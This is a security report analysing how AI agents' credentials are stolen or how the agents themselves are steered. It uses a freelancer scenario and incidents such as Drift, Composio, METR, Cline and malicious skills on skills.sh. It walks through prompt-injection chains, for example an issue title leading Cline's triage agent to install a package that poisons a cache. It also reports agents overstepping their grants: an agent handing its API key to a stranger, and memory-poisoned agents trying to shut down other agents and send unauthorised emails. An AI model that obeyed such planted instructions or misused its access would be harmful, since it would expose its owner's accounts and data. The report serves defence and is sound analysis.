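The table applies their four threats to the freelancer. The last two requirements, the log and the outside decision, apply to every row.

| Threat | How it could happen to the freelancer | Other requirements that address it |
|---|---|---|
| Confused deputy | An email leads the assistant to push a change the outsider wants | Traceable authority, narrowing, revocation |
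| Token theft and replay | A thief copies her mail token and uses it on his own computer | Credentials bound to a program, quick expiry, automatic key changes |
| Privilege escalation by injection | An email leads the assistant to request permission to send mail | Narrowing, quick expiry |
| Compromised sub-agent | The assistant gives a testing agent her full GitHub token, and an outsider controls that agent | Traceable authority, narrowing, revocation |

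Dantuluri and Sundi consider the eighth requirement the central one, because a hijacked model that controls access will grant it. They list bound credentials as a defense only against token theft, which fits the argument above that a steered agent still passes identity checks.

However, none of the requirements listed for preventing a confused deputy would do so reliably. The freelancer authorized the assistant to push to the client's repository. If its authority were limited to that repository, it could still push the outsider's change, and a permission check outside the model would allow it. Revoking the assistant's access would help only after she noticed the problem.

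The paper reports that an authorization broker, a program that checks every tool call outside the model, blocked all four threats. But the paper defines a confused deputy as an authorized agent that someone manipulates into using its authority in an unintended way, and it acknowledges that a hijacked agent can still use whatever its grant covers. The broker must therefore have blocked misuse that went beyond the grant, which is valuable but leaves the harder problem of misuse within the grant unsolved.

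Dantuluri and Sundi also measured how many of the 8,100 possible actions in a synthetic environment a compromised sub-agent could perform. Across 2,000 random scenarios, a sub-agent with the usual broad token could always perform all of them, while one behind the broker could perform 1.5 on average. Most of this gap follows from the design, because the broker allows only the actions in the delegated task, and somebody has to specify that task correctly. The more useful result is that each system an organisation adds increases what a sub-agent can do with a broad token, but not what it can do behind the broker.

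By default, agents get little of this protection. LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, three widely used frameworks, met none of the eight requirements, and the authorization rules for MCP met some, most of them only partly. The broker also can't stop an attacker who presents the victim program's identity along with a stolen token, so an intruder who controls the freelancer's laptop could probably get past it.

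### How far and how long an outsider can reach

Some invented but plausible numbers can illustrate the difference between copying and steering. Suppose the freelancer's mailbox holds 60,000 messages and receives 50 more a day, her GitHub token covers 14 repositories, and a thief can download ten messages a second. In one case, he copies her one-hour mail access token with 30 minutes left. In another, he copies the refresh token, which has no expiry date, along with the application details he needs to use it, and she notices after 90 days.

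In the steering case, the attacker sends an email that controls ten of the assistant's tool calls during a 20-minute session. He uses nine calls to search the mail, each returning 20 messages, and one to send the results out.

| | Copied access token | Copied refresh token | One steered session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | 30 minutes | 90 days | 20 minutes |
| Mail he can take | 18,000 messages | All 60,000, plus 4,500 new ones | 180 messages |
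| Code he can change | None | None | Any of 14 repositories, with at most ten pushes |
| What ends his access | The token expires | She withdraws her consent | The session ends |

The refresh token is far better than the other two for stealing mail. The thief can download the old messages in 100 minutes and then read new ones as they arrive. Steering the session gets him little mail, but it lets him change code, which no mail token can do. Steering doesn't always give an outsider more reach than copying, though, because a copy of her GitHub token would let him change the same 14 repositories for as long as the token lasted. Steering can also lead to copying: if one of the ten calls printed the refresh token, 20 minutes of steering would give him 90 days of access to her mail.

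Unlike a token, the agent also has memory. Many assistants save notes between sessions, and Siu and colleagues describe how an attacker can plant false information in those notes to affect later sessions. If one email left a lasting note in the freelancer's assistant that gave the outsider ten calls on each of the roughly 64 working days in those 90 days, he would control about 640 calls instead of ten.

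*Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a case from research by Shapira and colleagues in which someone other than the owner persuaded an agent to write a "constitution" with him. The agent's memory file linked to the document, which outsiders could edit online. Somebody later added "holidays" with instructions for each, and the agent tried to shut down other agents, remove people from a chat server and send unauthorized emails. Deleting the original conversation would not have removed those instructions. Stopping the main agent may not be enough either. Zhou and Zhang note that a delegated agent can carry on after its parent agent changes plan, and that a delayed operation can outlast its approval.

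An outsider who steers the assistant can also exploit the trust of the freelancer's contacts. A thief who has only her GitHub token can push a change in her name, but he has to guess what her client is expecting. The assistant has read the emails in which she promised the client a particular bug fix, so an outsider who steers it can hide his change in a delivery that the client is waiting for and may barely review.

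The agent can also obtain new credentials. If a user's tokens are bound to a key on her laptop, a thief elsewhere cannot renew them, but the agent renews them as part of its normal work. It can also request wider access, such as permission to send mail. She might well approve the request if the consent screen appears while the agent is doing a job she gave it.

These comparisons assume that the outsider has already succeeded. Dantuluri and Sundi used no live model in their tests, and Mellafe Zuvic's LangChain test began with a malicious call already written. Such tests can show that nothing stops a hijacked model from reaching the account, but not how often models are fooled. They are even less informative about how many criminals try, and a criminal who finds a refresh token in a plain-text file may have no reason to hijack the assistant.

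## Incidents of stolen tokens and exposed agent systems

In the main published cases of 2025 and 2026, criminals copied credentials, mostly from companies that store them for many customers, and used them without going through an agent. They rarely hijacked an agent. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, is the only victim that has clearly reported an outsider giving orders to a working agent. The outsider ordered it to hand over its key.

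### Drift and the gap between revocation and notice

Salesloft, which sells software for sales teams, owns Drift, an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, used Drift to let visitors to its site contact it. Like many other customers, it had connected Drift to Salesforce, the service where it keeps client records and support requests. Salesloft held the OAuth tokens for these connections, so an intruder at Salesloft could reach many companies at once.

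According to Salesloft's explanation, reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*, an intruder got into its GitHub account and, between March and June 2025, downloaded material from several repositories, added a guest user and set up workflows. The intruder then got into Drift's cloud systems on Amazon Web Services (AWS) and took its customers' tokens. CyberScoop pointed out that Salesloft had not explained how the intruder got into the GitHub account.

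According to Google's report on the campaign, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the attacker used the tokens from 8 August until at least 18 August. He exported large volumes of Salesforce records and searched them for passwords, AWS keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data service. Larsen and colleagues think his main aim was to collect these credentials. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 "potentially impacted" organisations, a figure that may include some that lost no data.

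Cloudflare (2025) published a detailed timeline of its own case.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 August | The thief logs in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account with Drift's credential |
| 17 August | He copies the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes, then deletes the export job |
| 20 August | Salesloft revokes Drift's Salesforce connections for all customers and posts a notice on its website |
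| 23 August | Salesforce and Salesloft notify Cloudflare |
| 26–29 August | Cloudflare replaces 104 of its API tokens that it has found in the stolen text |
| 2 September | Cloudflare notifies the affected customers |

The revocation came three days after the thief copied Cloudflare's data. It ended his access to Salesforce, but he still had the secrets in the text he had copied. Cloudflare does not ask customers to include keys in support requests, but some paste them in while troubleshooting. If the freelancer had done so, the thief would have had her token for at least nine days before Cloudflare replaced it, and she would have learned of the theft after sixteen days. Cloudflare found no suspicious activity involving the 104 tokens.

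The tokens Salesforce received were valid, but the requests showed other signs of misuse. Larsen and colleagues list requests from Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, and from a client that identified itself as "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher/1.0". Cloudflare now recommends accepting connections that use such tokens only from known network addresses, which would probably have blocked requests made with a copied token.

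The first estimate of the damage was too low. On 26 August, Google's report repeated Salesloft's assurance that the campaign had not affected customers who didn't connect Drift to Salesforce. Two days later, Google confirmed that the thief had also taken tokens for Drift Email. The thief had used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of accounts on Google Workspace, Google's mail and document service for businesses. Google then revoked those tokens, which may have kept working for a week after Salesloft's revocation.

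The thief used the chat agent's access to customer records. Neither Google nor Cloudflare reports any change to what the agent told visitors.

### One employee's consent at Vercel

In June 2025, Context.ai released an office suite with AI agents that helped build presentations, documents and spreadsheets. Users could also let the agents act in their other applications. Vercel, which hosts websites and web applications, was not a customer. But at least one of its employees signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions, as Context.ai explains in its *Security Update* (2026).

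Context.ai found an intruder in its AWS systems in March 2026. It hired the security firm CrowdStrike, informed a customer it had identified as affected, and shut down the product. It concluded only in April, using information from Vercel, that the intruder had probably also copied OAuth tokens, which the shutdown would not have cancelled.

According to Vercel's security bulletin, which the company has updated several times (Vercel, 2026), the attacker took over the employee's Google Workspace account and used it to get into the employee's Vercel account and then Vercel's internal systems. There the attacker decrypted customers' environment variables, but only those not marked as sensitive, a setting that prevents anyone from reading a variable back later. Unmarked variables can still hold API keys and database passwords. One employee's consent to Context.ai, an AI product, had therefore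 exposed the credentials of Vercel's customers.

Vercel does not say how many customers were affected. It first referred to a "limited subset" and later to a "small number" of additional accounts. It also found a few customer accounts with signs of compromise apparently unrelated to this breach. Vercel advised customers to replace exposed secrets before deleting a project, because a stolen database password still works after the project is deleted.

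It is unclear how long the attacker had access. Vercel disclosed the breach on 19 April and declared the incident closed on 16 October. Trend Micro, a security company, traces the breach to around February, when an *infostealer*, malware that searches a computer for passwords and other secrets, infected Context.ai. TechNadu's *Vercel Investigation Discovers More Compromised Accounts in Context.ai Breach* attributes information about a Context.ai employee to Hudson Rock, a cybercrime intelligence company. Context.ai did not mention an infostealer in its statement, so it has not confirmed this first step.

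The attacker's identity is also uncertain. The Hacker News (2026) reported that someone using the name ShinyHunters claimed responsibility and offered the data for $2 million, but a claim from someone trying to sell the data is weak evidence.

The two companies also emphasise different mistakes. Vercel traces the incident to Context.ai, while Context.ai points out that Vercel's settings apparently let an employee give an outside product such broad access. Both accounts are probably right. A stricter rule in Vercel's Google Workspace could have blocked that access, whatever happened later at Context.ai.

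### A break-in at a company that stores agents' tokens

Composio connects developers' agents to services such as GitHub and Gmail, and stores the tokens they need for access. Composio's *Two questions every security review asks us* traces a single tool call through its systems. The agent presents a Composio API key. Composio checks the request and refreshes the user's token. A container created for that one call then attaches the credential and contacts the outside service.

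The agent itself doesn't need the user's token in this design, which helps if someone steers it into revealing its secrets. But an intruder who can run code where Composio attaches the tokens may be able to collect those of many users. One got into the sandbox where Composio runs its tools in May 2026. Composio (2026) describes the attack in its security bulletin:

1. The attacker tried many combinations of exploits, using attack patterns that a language model had generated, until he got a foothold in an internal agentic tool. Composio used this tool to monitor its systems and report broken connections.
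2. He abused the tool to gain greater access to the automated systems that repair connections.
3. He registered malicious tool definitions in the sandbox.
4. He gained further privileges until he could run any code he liked there.

Registering a malicious tool definition is a way to replace part of what an agent runs. It is less clear whether the attacker also steered the monitoring tool. Composio says he "abused" it, which could mean that he gave it instructions or exploited an ordinary software flaw.

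Composio lists just over 5,000 leaked connections, about 0.3% of its active total. All but about 40 were to GitHub, and one of Composio's own GitHub tokens gave access to its production code. The attacker probably also had access to a cache containing 5,241 Composio API keys. With one of these keys, the attacker might have been able to make tool calls as a developer's agent, using whatever accounts the agent's users had connected.

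Composio told customers to check their GitHub activity between 1:05 and 9:15 a.m. Pacific time on 21 May. In a clean-up that took days, it revoked its users' GitHub tokens, cancelled what other credentials it could across about 100 services and asked more than 50 outside providers to look for exposed credentials. It also deleted every API key that customers had created before late on 22 May, which broke any application whose developer had not yet switched to a new key.

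Even so, Composio could not cancel every credential itself. For most connections that used an API key, the user had to cancel the key at the service. Google also refused to let Composio revoke some tokens, including those for apps that a company's administrator had approved. Composio warned that deleting a connection on its platform might leave the token working at the service. A user could therefore think she had cut off an agent's access while a thief's copy of the token still worked. Composio has since changed how it encrypts credentials and now lets customers manage their own encryption keys.

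News of the breach had to pass through several companies to reach the people whose accounts were at risk. Hyperagent, which used Composio to connect its product to outside data, learned late on 21 May that the breach had affected some of its customers' GitHub tokens, according to its *Composio Security Incident* (2026). According to Hatz AI's *Composio Tool Deprecation*, Composio first told Hatz that Hatz was not affected. Late on 23 May, Composio recommended that all users replace their keys and reset their connections, and Hatz switched off the integrations.

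Accounts of the attack also differ. In *The Composio Breach*, Kapoor (2026) says it began with a stolen Gmail token, which let the attacker read an employee's inbox and intercept login links. Composio confirms that the attacker used employees' Gmail tokens this way to enter auxiliary systems, but it describes the agentic tool as the initial foothold. Kapoor also counts all 5,241 API keys in the cache as stolen, for a total of 10,242 credentials, while Composio says only that the attacker likely had access to the cache. Nobody has publicly established what the attacker did with the GitHub tokens.

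### The agent that gave up its key

In the METR case, a researcher was running agents on a personal cloud server in March 2026. The researcher had deliberately made the server's dashboard reachable from the internet, behind a Google login. But the dashboard was "vibe-coded" (mostly written by an AI), and its login check *failed open*, meaning that it let everyone in when it broke. The system was exposed for several days, according to METR (2026).

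METR suspects that the attacker searched lists of newly registered websites for names that suggested AI agents. He asked an agent directly for its model provider API key, and got it. He also added his own SSH key to the server so he could log back in.

Because the login check was broken, he could talk to the agent as if he were its user and did not need to hide an instruction in an email or web page. Under the model providers' rankings, a person in that position has a user's authority. Separating data from commands more effectively would not have helped, because his request came through the channel meant for commands.

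Once the attacker had the key, he no longer needed the agent. Over three weeks, he used it to make about $600,000 worth of calls to public models, so this was mainly a case of token jacking. METR lost no money because the model developer had given it the credits. METR does not report what he used the models for.

METR gives several reasons for not noticing sooner. Its evaluations use huge numbers of tokens, and its staff were used to spurious errors about usage limits. Its internal dashboard did not show every user the data on requests that had hit those limits. The credits were free, so no bill drew attention to the usage, and METR could not set a spending limit on the key.

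When staff realised that the extra use was not part of an evaluation, they traced it to the researcher's server. METR shut the server down, replaced every credential on it, revoked the researcher's access and wiped the researcher's laptop. Neither METR nor its security consultant, Calif, found any compromise beyond the one key. The key gave access only to public models, and the researcher had no access to METR's more sensitive credentials or data.

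The attacker could presumably have used his SSH access to control other agents on the server, but METR does not report that he did. Replacing only the API key would have left him with that access, which he could possibly have used to get the new key.

### Access without known misuse

Moltbook is a social network where AI agents post and comment. Its founder said he wrote none of its code himself. *Hacking Moltbook* describes how researchers at the cloud-security company Wiz found in January 2026 that anyone could read and change the site's whole database. The site's public code contained a key to the database, which ran on the database service Supabase. Publishing such a key is safe on Supabase if the site's owner sets rules on which rows each visitor can access, but Moltbook had set no such rules.

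The database contained about 1.5 million agent tokens. Anyone with a token could post and send messages on Moltbook as that agent. This is much less than control of the agent itself, because a Moltbook token does not open the owner's mailbox or change the agent's software. Far fewer people were exposed than tokens, since about 17,000 people owned all the agents and anyone could register as many as they liked. Some private messages contained OpenAI API keys in plain text, which were more immediately useful to a thief than the tokens.

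Agents on Moltbook read one another's posts, so an outsider could have edited a popular post to include a prompt injection and possibly taken control of agents that read it. Wiz showed that outsiders could edit posts by changing one to a harmless test message, but does not report testing whether any agent would follow an injected instruction.

Wiz reported the exposed database to Moltbook at 22:06 UTC on 31 January, and Moltbook finished securing it just under three hours later. Moltbook secured the table of tokens first, at 23:29. An hour later, Wiz found that it could still change posts, and Moltbook blocked that at 00:44. Wiz then found more exposed tables, and Moltbook secured the last of them at 01:00. Another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, had found the same fault independently. Wiz does not say how long the database had been open, and its timeline does not mention Moltbook replacing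 any of the exposed tokens.

By contrast, an actual thief obtained files from a user of OpenClaw, agent software for a personal assistant that runs on the user's own machine. Hudson Rock reported in February 2026 that an infostealer had copied the user's OpenClaw settings, including a token for the gateway, through which other programs connect to the agent, and the private key that identified the user's device. The malware also took the assistant's standing instructions and memory files.

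According to Hudson Rock, the thief could use the token to connect to the agent remotely if the gateway's port was exposed to other machines. He might also use it to impersonate the user's client in requests to the gateway, though he would presumably still need a way to reach the gateway. The private key could let him sign messages as the user's device and perhaps get past checks meant to block unknown devices.

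Hudson Rock does not report that the port was exposed or that the thief tried to connect. He may not have realised what he had, because the malware took the files in a general sweep for certain file types and folder names. The warning that he could achieve a "total compromise" of the victim's digital identity is an assessment by Hudson Rock's own AI system and is not based on anything he is known to have done. Hudson Rock's claim that the memory files contained private messages and calendar events is also an inference, based on an instruction to the assistant to be bold about reading and organising things.

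METR had a near miss in May 2026 involving its public page for viewing AI transcripts. The page allowed database queries, and a bug made unpublished evaluation data accessible, including some sensitive data that should not have been in that database. Attackers probed the page, but METR found no sign that they discovered the bug. METR took the page down after a tip that hackers were targeting it, then restored it a few days later without noticing the bug. An independent researcher eventually reported the bug, and METR paid a bounty.

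### Thieves who run their own agents

The attackers who targeted METR in May used agents heavily to find weaknesses. Composio suspects its attacker also had help from advanced AI, mainly because he moved so quickly. Google has published a more specific case from the second quarter of 2026, which its security firm Mandiant investigated.

An attacker suspected of being financially motivated broke into an organisation's cloud systems, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026). The attacker then combined an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of agent instructions into a system that scanned for weaknesses and harvested credentials. The agents followed playbooks in text files, and fixed errors and changed network addresses without an operator. The campaign compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours.

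Reports differ slightly on what those six hours covered. CyberInsider says the attacker built and launched the operation in that time, while eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools* quotes Google as saying the attackers "completed" the campaign.

The thief in this case deployed the agents himself, so they did what he wanted without being hijacked. But the speed of the attack is a problem for account holders. Cloudflare waited three days after the Drift revocation to hear that it was affected, about twelve times as long as this campaign lasted.

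The outsider can also be an AI agent. In July 2026, OpenAI's test agents used stolen credentials in an attack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

### Where an outsider controlled an agent

The table separates use of an agent's access from control of the agent itself.

| Case | What the outsider did with the access | Evidence that he controlled an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | Copied Salesforce records and read some mail | None reported |
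| Vercel | Took over an employee's account and read customers' secrets | None reported |
| Composio | Ran code in the sandbox; use of the GitHub tokens unknown | He abused an internal agentic tool, by an unspecified method |
| METR, March 2026 | Used about $600,000 in model credits | Yes: an agent gave him its key on request |
| Moltbook | Researchers read the database and changed a post | None; an injected post might have steered agents |
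| OpenClaw | No use reported | None; remote connection depended on an exposed port |
| Google's six-hour case | Harvested thousands of credentials | He ran his own agents and did not need to take over anyone else's |

These cases cannot show how often either kind of attack happens, because they include only attacks that someone noticed and chose to publish. Many of the accounts also come from organizations with something to sell or defend. Hudson Rock, Wiz, Trend Micro and Google sell security products or services, so they have a reason to stress what a thief could do. Victims have a reason to make the attacker sound formidable. Vercel and Composio both describe their attackers as highly sophisticated or skilled, citing their speed and knowledge of the companies' systems. METR showed its post to several of the AI companies it works with before publication and made minor wording changes in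 response.

Victims often know more than outside commentators, but their first accounts can be wrong. Salesloft, for example, wrongly said at first that customers without a Salesforce connection were unaffected. Later accounts still have gaps. Salesloft traced the intruder's path from its GitHub account to its customers' tokens but did not explain how the intruder got into the GitHub account.

Published cases probably also over-represent token copying. A thief who uses a copied token may leave an unfamiliar network address in the log, as happened with Drift, while a steered agent uses its usual address and token. The lack of steering in these reports is therefore only weak evidence that criminals rarely try it.

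## Incidents of compromised packages, skills and build systems

A thief can gain access to the freelancer's laptop if she installs his code. Developers get much of their software as *packages* from public registries, such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. Most packages depend on others, which the installer also fetches, so one command can bring in code from people she has never heard of. An npm package can run a script during installation, and Python runs certain files whenever it starts, even if no program uses the package they came with. All of this code runs with her rights, so it can read her stored tokens without involving the assistant.

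Users can also install instructions for an agent, in the form of skills. An agent that follows a skill's text will run commands and use its owner's logged-in sessions. Unit 42, the research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, argues that installing a malicious skill gives away complete control over the agent's identity, because nothing isolates the skill's logic from the agent's authority. "Complete" seems too strong for a skill made only of text, because the agent may never open it or refuse to follow it.

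The cases below differ in what does the attacker's work once his files reach the victim's machine.

| What the attacker spreads | What happens on the victim's machine | Does her agent work for him? | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| A package that steals keys | The package's own code collects credentials and sends them out | No | LiteLLM, twice; Shai-Hulud; Microsoft's agent-framework |
| Code or settings that use agent software already there | The code gives the agent a task, or the settings make the agent software run a program | Sometimes | Nx in 2025; Microsoft's Azure/durabletask in June 2026 |
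| A malicious skill | The agent reads the attacker's instructions and carries them out | Yes, if it follows them | The cloned skills on skills.sh |

The Cline case fits none of these rows, because the agent at risk belonged to the software's publisher and not to its users.

### From an issue title to a release of Cline

Cline is an open-source coding agent that, according to its developers, has 5 million installs. On 21 December 2025, they set up Claude to sort the bug reports and requests, called *issues*, that people post on Cline's GitHub page. Claude ran in GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs called *workflows*. Claude could run shell commands, and anyone with a GitHub account could start it by opening an issue.

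The triage agent could read the code on GitHub and write to issues but couldn't push changes, according to Rizwan (2026) in *Post-mortem*, the company's own account. However, all the repository's workflows shared a cache, which saves them from downloading the same files each time. The nightly release workflow loaded files from that cache and also held the tokens for publishing Cline. In *Clinejection*, security researcher Adnan Khan, writing as adnanthekhan (2026), worked out how an outsider could use an issue title to obtain those tokens.

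| Step | How it works | Evidence that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Steer the triage agent | The workflow copies the issue's title into Claude's prompt. The title tells Claude to install a package that the outsider controls. | Khan did this in a mirror of the repository, where Claude complied every time. Nobody has published the issue a real attacker used. |
| Poison the cache | The package's code fills the cache with junk until GitHub discards the genuine files, then stores altered ones in their place. | Nightly runs failed between 31 January and 3 February in a way typical of Khan's own demonstration tool. He could not tell how the intruder got in. |
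| Take the publishing tokens | The nightly release loads the altered files, which read its tokens. | An anonymous emailer told Khan on 10 February that he had working tokens for npm and for OpenVSX, a marketplace for editor extensions. |
| Publish a release | The thief uses the npm token to publish his own version. | Cline confirms that someone did this on 17 February. |

Cline's tokens for nightly releases could also publish main releases, because the extension marketplaces tied each token to the publisher and Cline used one npm package for both kinds of release.

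There is strong evidence that any GitHub user could have steered Cline's agent, but the evidence that somebody did is only circumstantial. Khan only presumes that whoever published the altered version had used the flaw he found. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* (2026) says nobody has publicly confirmed how the thief got the token, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* (2026) says the exploit "reportedly" happened.

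Cline had time to prevent the release. Khan reported the flaw on 1 January, tried three more times to reach the company and published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the triage agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its tokens. On 11 February, it told him that it had revoked all the old ones, but its staff had deleted the wrong npm token. They had checked npm's page for the organisation's tokens, which showed none active but did not list the exposed token. According to Rizwan, Cline now tests whether the old credential still works.

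The thief published his version at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February. Cline and SafeDep compared it with the previous release and found the program itself unchanged. The only altered file had a new version number and a script that installed OpenClaw, the personal-assistant software whose settings a thief copied in the Hudson Rock case. Cline released a clean version about eight hours later. StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads by then, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* (2026). Some of these may have been repeat downloads by build systems, so fewer people may have been affected.

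OpenClaw is legitimate software, and installing an agent does not by itself give an attacker control of it. Henrik Plate of the security company Endor Labs told The Hacker News (2026) that the impact was low, partly because the script did not install or start OpenClaw's gateway. If the freelancer had installed this version, she would have had an unwanted assistant on her laptop with no accounts connected to it. No source reports that the thief gave any of these assistants an order. But SafeDep points out that the same script could have stolen keys from every machine that ran it.

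Rizwan says that giving shell access to an AI that reads strangers' text is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access". Cline has removed its AI triage workflows, stopped using the cache in release workflows and given up long-lived npm tokens. GitHub now confirms the release workflow's identity with a short-lived signed token, using the OpenID Connect (OIDC) standard. Each release also has an *attestation*, a signed record of the source code and workflow that produced it. Plate advises publishers to disable the older tokens as well, and users to watch for packages whose attestations suddenly disappear.

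### A worm that spreads with stolen publishing tokens

The attacker who stole Cline's publishing token used it for a single release. Shai-Hulud, a worm that first spread through npm in September 2025, automatically takes publishing tokens from developers' machines and uses them to infect other packages those developers maintain. If someone who installs an infected package also has a publishing token, the worm can use it to reach everyone who installs that person's packages.

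A related campaign called Mini Shai-Hulud began on 11 May 2026. The attackers published malicious versions of more than 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages, according to the software company LiteLLM (2026). One of the PyPI packages was the official Python package of Mistral AI, a model provider. Tom's Hardware (2026) reports that the malicious code ran as soon as a program loaded the package, then downloaded and started a second program. LiteLLM's software calls Mistral's models but was not affected, because it contacts Mistral directly instead of using the package.

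SANS Internet Storm Center, a site that tracks security threats, reports that attackers collected OIDC credentials through TanStack, a popular family of JavaScript packages, on 11 May and used them a week later to publish a tampered version of Nx Console, a code-editor extension, through a verified publisher's account. They also infected packages through a maintainer's npm account and put a malicious version of Microsoft's durabletask on PyPI. Within 72 hours, the attacks had reached GitHub, Microsoft and developers' machines at several AI labs. By the end of that week, somebody had posted the worm's source code on GitHub and copycats were using it, so later attacks that use the same methods may come from someone else.

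The worm needed no help from an agent, though the credentials that a developer stores for one give it more to steal.

### LiteLLM in March and October

LiteLLM is an *API router*, which forwards an agent's requests to a model provider and relays the replies. It supports many providers, so a company that runs it may keep the keys for all of them in one place.

In March 2026, attackers probably compromised LiteLLM through Trivy, a tool its build system used to scan software for weaknesses. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* reports that on 19 March, attackers pointed the version labels of Trivy's GitHub Actions add-on to a malicious release, so workflows set to use a familiar version got the attackers' code instead. LiteLLM's *Security Update* says that its maintainers believe the compromise started there, and that someone then bypassed the release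 process and uploaded two versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI on 24 March.

Those versions collected SSH keys, cloud credentials, database passwords and anything in environment variables, then sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's. HiddenLayer's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) explains that the second version also contained a file that ran whenever Python started. The file started a new copy of Python, which ran the file again and started another copy, until a developer's computer ran out of memory. He looked for the cause, which helped expose the attack. PyPI quarantined both versions after about 40 minutes.

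Many victims may not have known that they used LiteLLM, because agent frameworks and MCP servers can install it as a dependency. People who ran the official LiteLLM container image were not affected, because it specified exact, older versions of its components.

LiteLLM rebuilt its release system afterwards, with isolated environments and stricter checks, but a mistake in May let attackers get around these measures in October. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) describes what the company's investigation found. On 27 May, LiteLLM accidentally published a settings file containing the master key to its Agent Platform, a tool for running and coordinating agents. Staff quickly noticed, overwrote the file and identified the keys they needed to cancel, but they did not cancel the master key.

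On 10 October, an intruder used this key to enter the platform, where he found a GitHub token that LiteLLM had put there so its agents could propose code changes. The token belonged to an owner of the company's GitHub organisation and nobody had limited its scope, so the intruder gained owner-level access to every repository. That evening, he ran workflows on temporary branches to collect two engineers' GitHub tokens, and deleted the records minutes later.

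LiteLLM normally required an authorised engineer to start a release and a special account to approve it. That account was locked to a device in LiteLLM's office. In the week of the attack, LiteLLM had relaxed this rule so that it could publish more often, and any two engineers could start and approve a release between them. On 21 October, the intruder pointed the release system at a lookalike repository, whose owner's name differed from LiteLLM's by one hyphen. He started the release with one engineer's token and approved it with a second engineer's.

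The malicious version reached PyPI at about 11:40 UTC. A researcher at the security company Upwind reported it at 12:06, but PyPI did not quarantine it until 13:23. The last of the public container images stayed up until 14:20. The malicious version stole credentials and installed tools that let the attacker run further code.

LiteLLM acknowledges that its own pipeline built and signed this version. Such a signature confirms which system produced the software, but not that the company wanted to release it. The two-person rule had a similar weakness because it only counted tokens, and one outsider held both.

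The company says that some of its statements on the day were inaccurate and treats its report of 23 October as the definitive account. The reported sequence of events does not include the intruder giving LiteLLM's agents a task. He could presumably have done so with the master key to their platform, but he had more use for the agents' token.

### Malware that uses the victim's own agent

Malicious versions of the Nx packages, which developers use to build software, appeared on npm in August 2025 in an attack known as "s1ngularity". News summaries in FeedBagel's *Microsoft open source packages compromised with credential-stealing malware targeting AI coding agents* describe code that scanned victims' files for credentials and installation scripts that created unauthorised GitHub repositories.

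According to widely repeated accounts, the malware also looked for AI command-line tools on each machine and instructed them to search for secrets. The figures usually cited are 2,349 credentials from 1,079 machines. FeedBagel's summaries don't confirm the use of AI tools or the totals, so these details are less certain than the theft itself. The totals also don't separate credentials found by AI tools from those found by ordinary file scanning.

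If those accounts are right, an outsider directed strangers' agents in this attack. His code ran with the victim's rights and could start her assistant just as she does, so he would not have needed a prompt injection hidden in an email. The goal was still to copy credentials, and an assistant might find secrets that a fixed list of file names would miss, such as a password in old notes.

In June 2026, someone used a compromised contributor's account to add configuration files to Microsoft's Azure/durabletask repository on GitHub, according to StepSecurity, which sells protection for build systems. The same account had also been involved in the earlier attack on the durabletask package. The files made a program run automatically when a developer opened the repository in an AI coding tool or code editor. Phoenix Security's *Miasma Worm Reaches Microsoft Azure and PyPI* (2026) names Claude Code,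 Gemini CLI, Cursor and VS Code as the affected tools and says the program collected credentials.

In this attack, a settings file caused the agent software to start the program. The model did not have to read or obey anything, so better training of the model would not have helped. A freelancer who downloads a client's repository can receive, along with the code, instructions that her tools will carry out before she has asked them to do anything.

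Hours later, an automated GitHub system disabled 73 Microsoft repositories in 105 seconds. Phoenix Security reports that one of them was the official tool for deploying Azure Functions through GitHub, so disabling it broke build systems that relied on the tool at companies around the world.

### Skills that changed after people began installing them

In the July 2026 campaign on skills.sh, Vercel's directory of skills, the attacker addressed the agent directly. *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain*, by Zenity Labs, a security company's research team, reconstructs how the attacker used the account name karli-paperclip to impersonate two AI tools, Paperclip and Browser Use.

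On 2 July, the attacker made a full copy of Paperclip's public code under a similar organisation name. The copy included Paperclip's genuine skills, which appeared on skills.sh by 5 July and began to gather installs. He altered them only on 11 July, when they were already on the directory's list of trending skills, so anyone who examined them before then would have found nothing wrong.

The main file of each skill still described a legitimate task. The attacker put the harmful instructions in a separate setup guide, which the agent was supposed to open only if it needed to install or start Paperclip. Skill authors often split text this way so that an agent loads only what it needs. Several skills referred the agent to another skill, which then referred it to the guide. A person who read only the first file would not have seen the harmful command.

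The guide presented the attacker's copy as the only supported way to install Paperclip and steered agents away from the genuine package. It also told them to download and run a program from his server. On a Mac or Linux machine, that program checked 127 locations for SSH keys, cloud credentials, code-host tokens and the settings of AI coding tools, then sent him whatever it found.

Zenity Labs counted more than 1.7 million installs across the skills by 2 August, but this is not a count of victims. Vercel's counter does not identify separate users. Several skills showed nearly 300,000 installs each, so one user who installed the whole set may have been counted several times. Some installs also came before 11 July, while the skills were still clean. Even an agent with an altered skill had no reason to open the guide unless it was setting up Paperclip. The counter may not reliably measure popularity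 either, since one skill already had 2,264 installs three days after the attacker created his copy.

When Zenity Labs ran the skills in a test environment, the attacker's server delivered the program, which then collected credentials. The researchers also say that the skills made victims' agents run the program, but they identify no victims and do not know how many there were. Surveys of the skill directories address how common such skills are.

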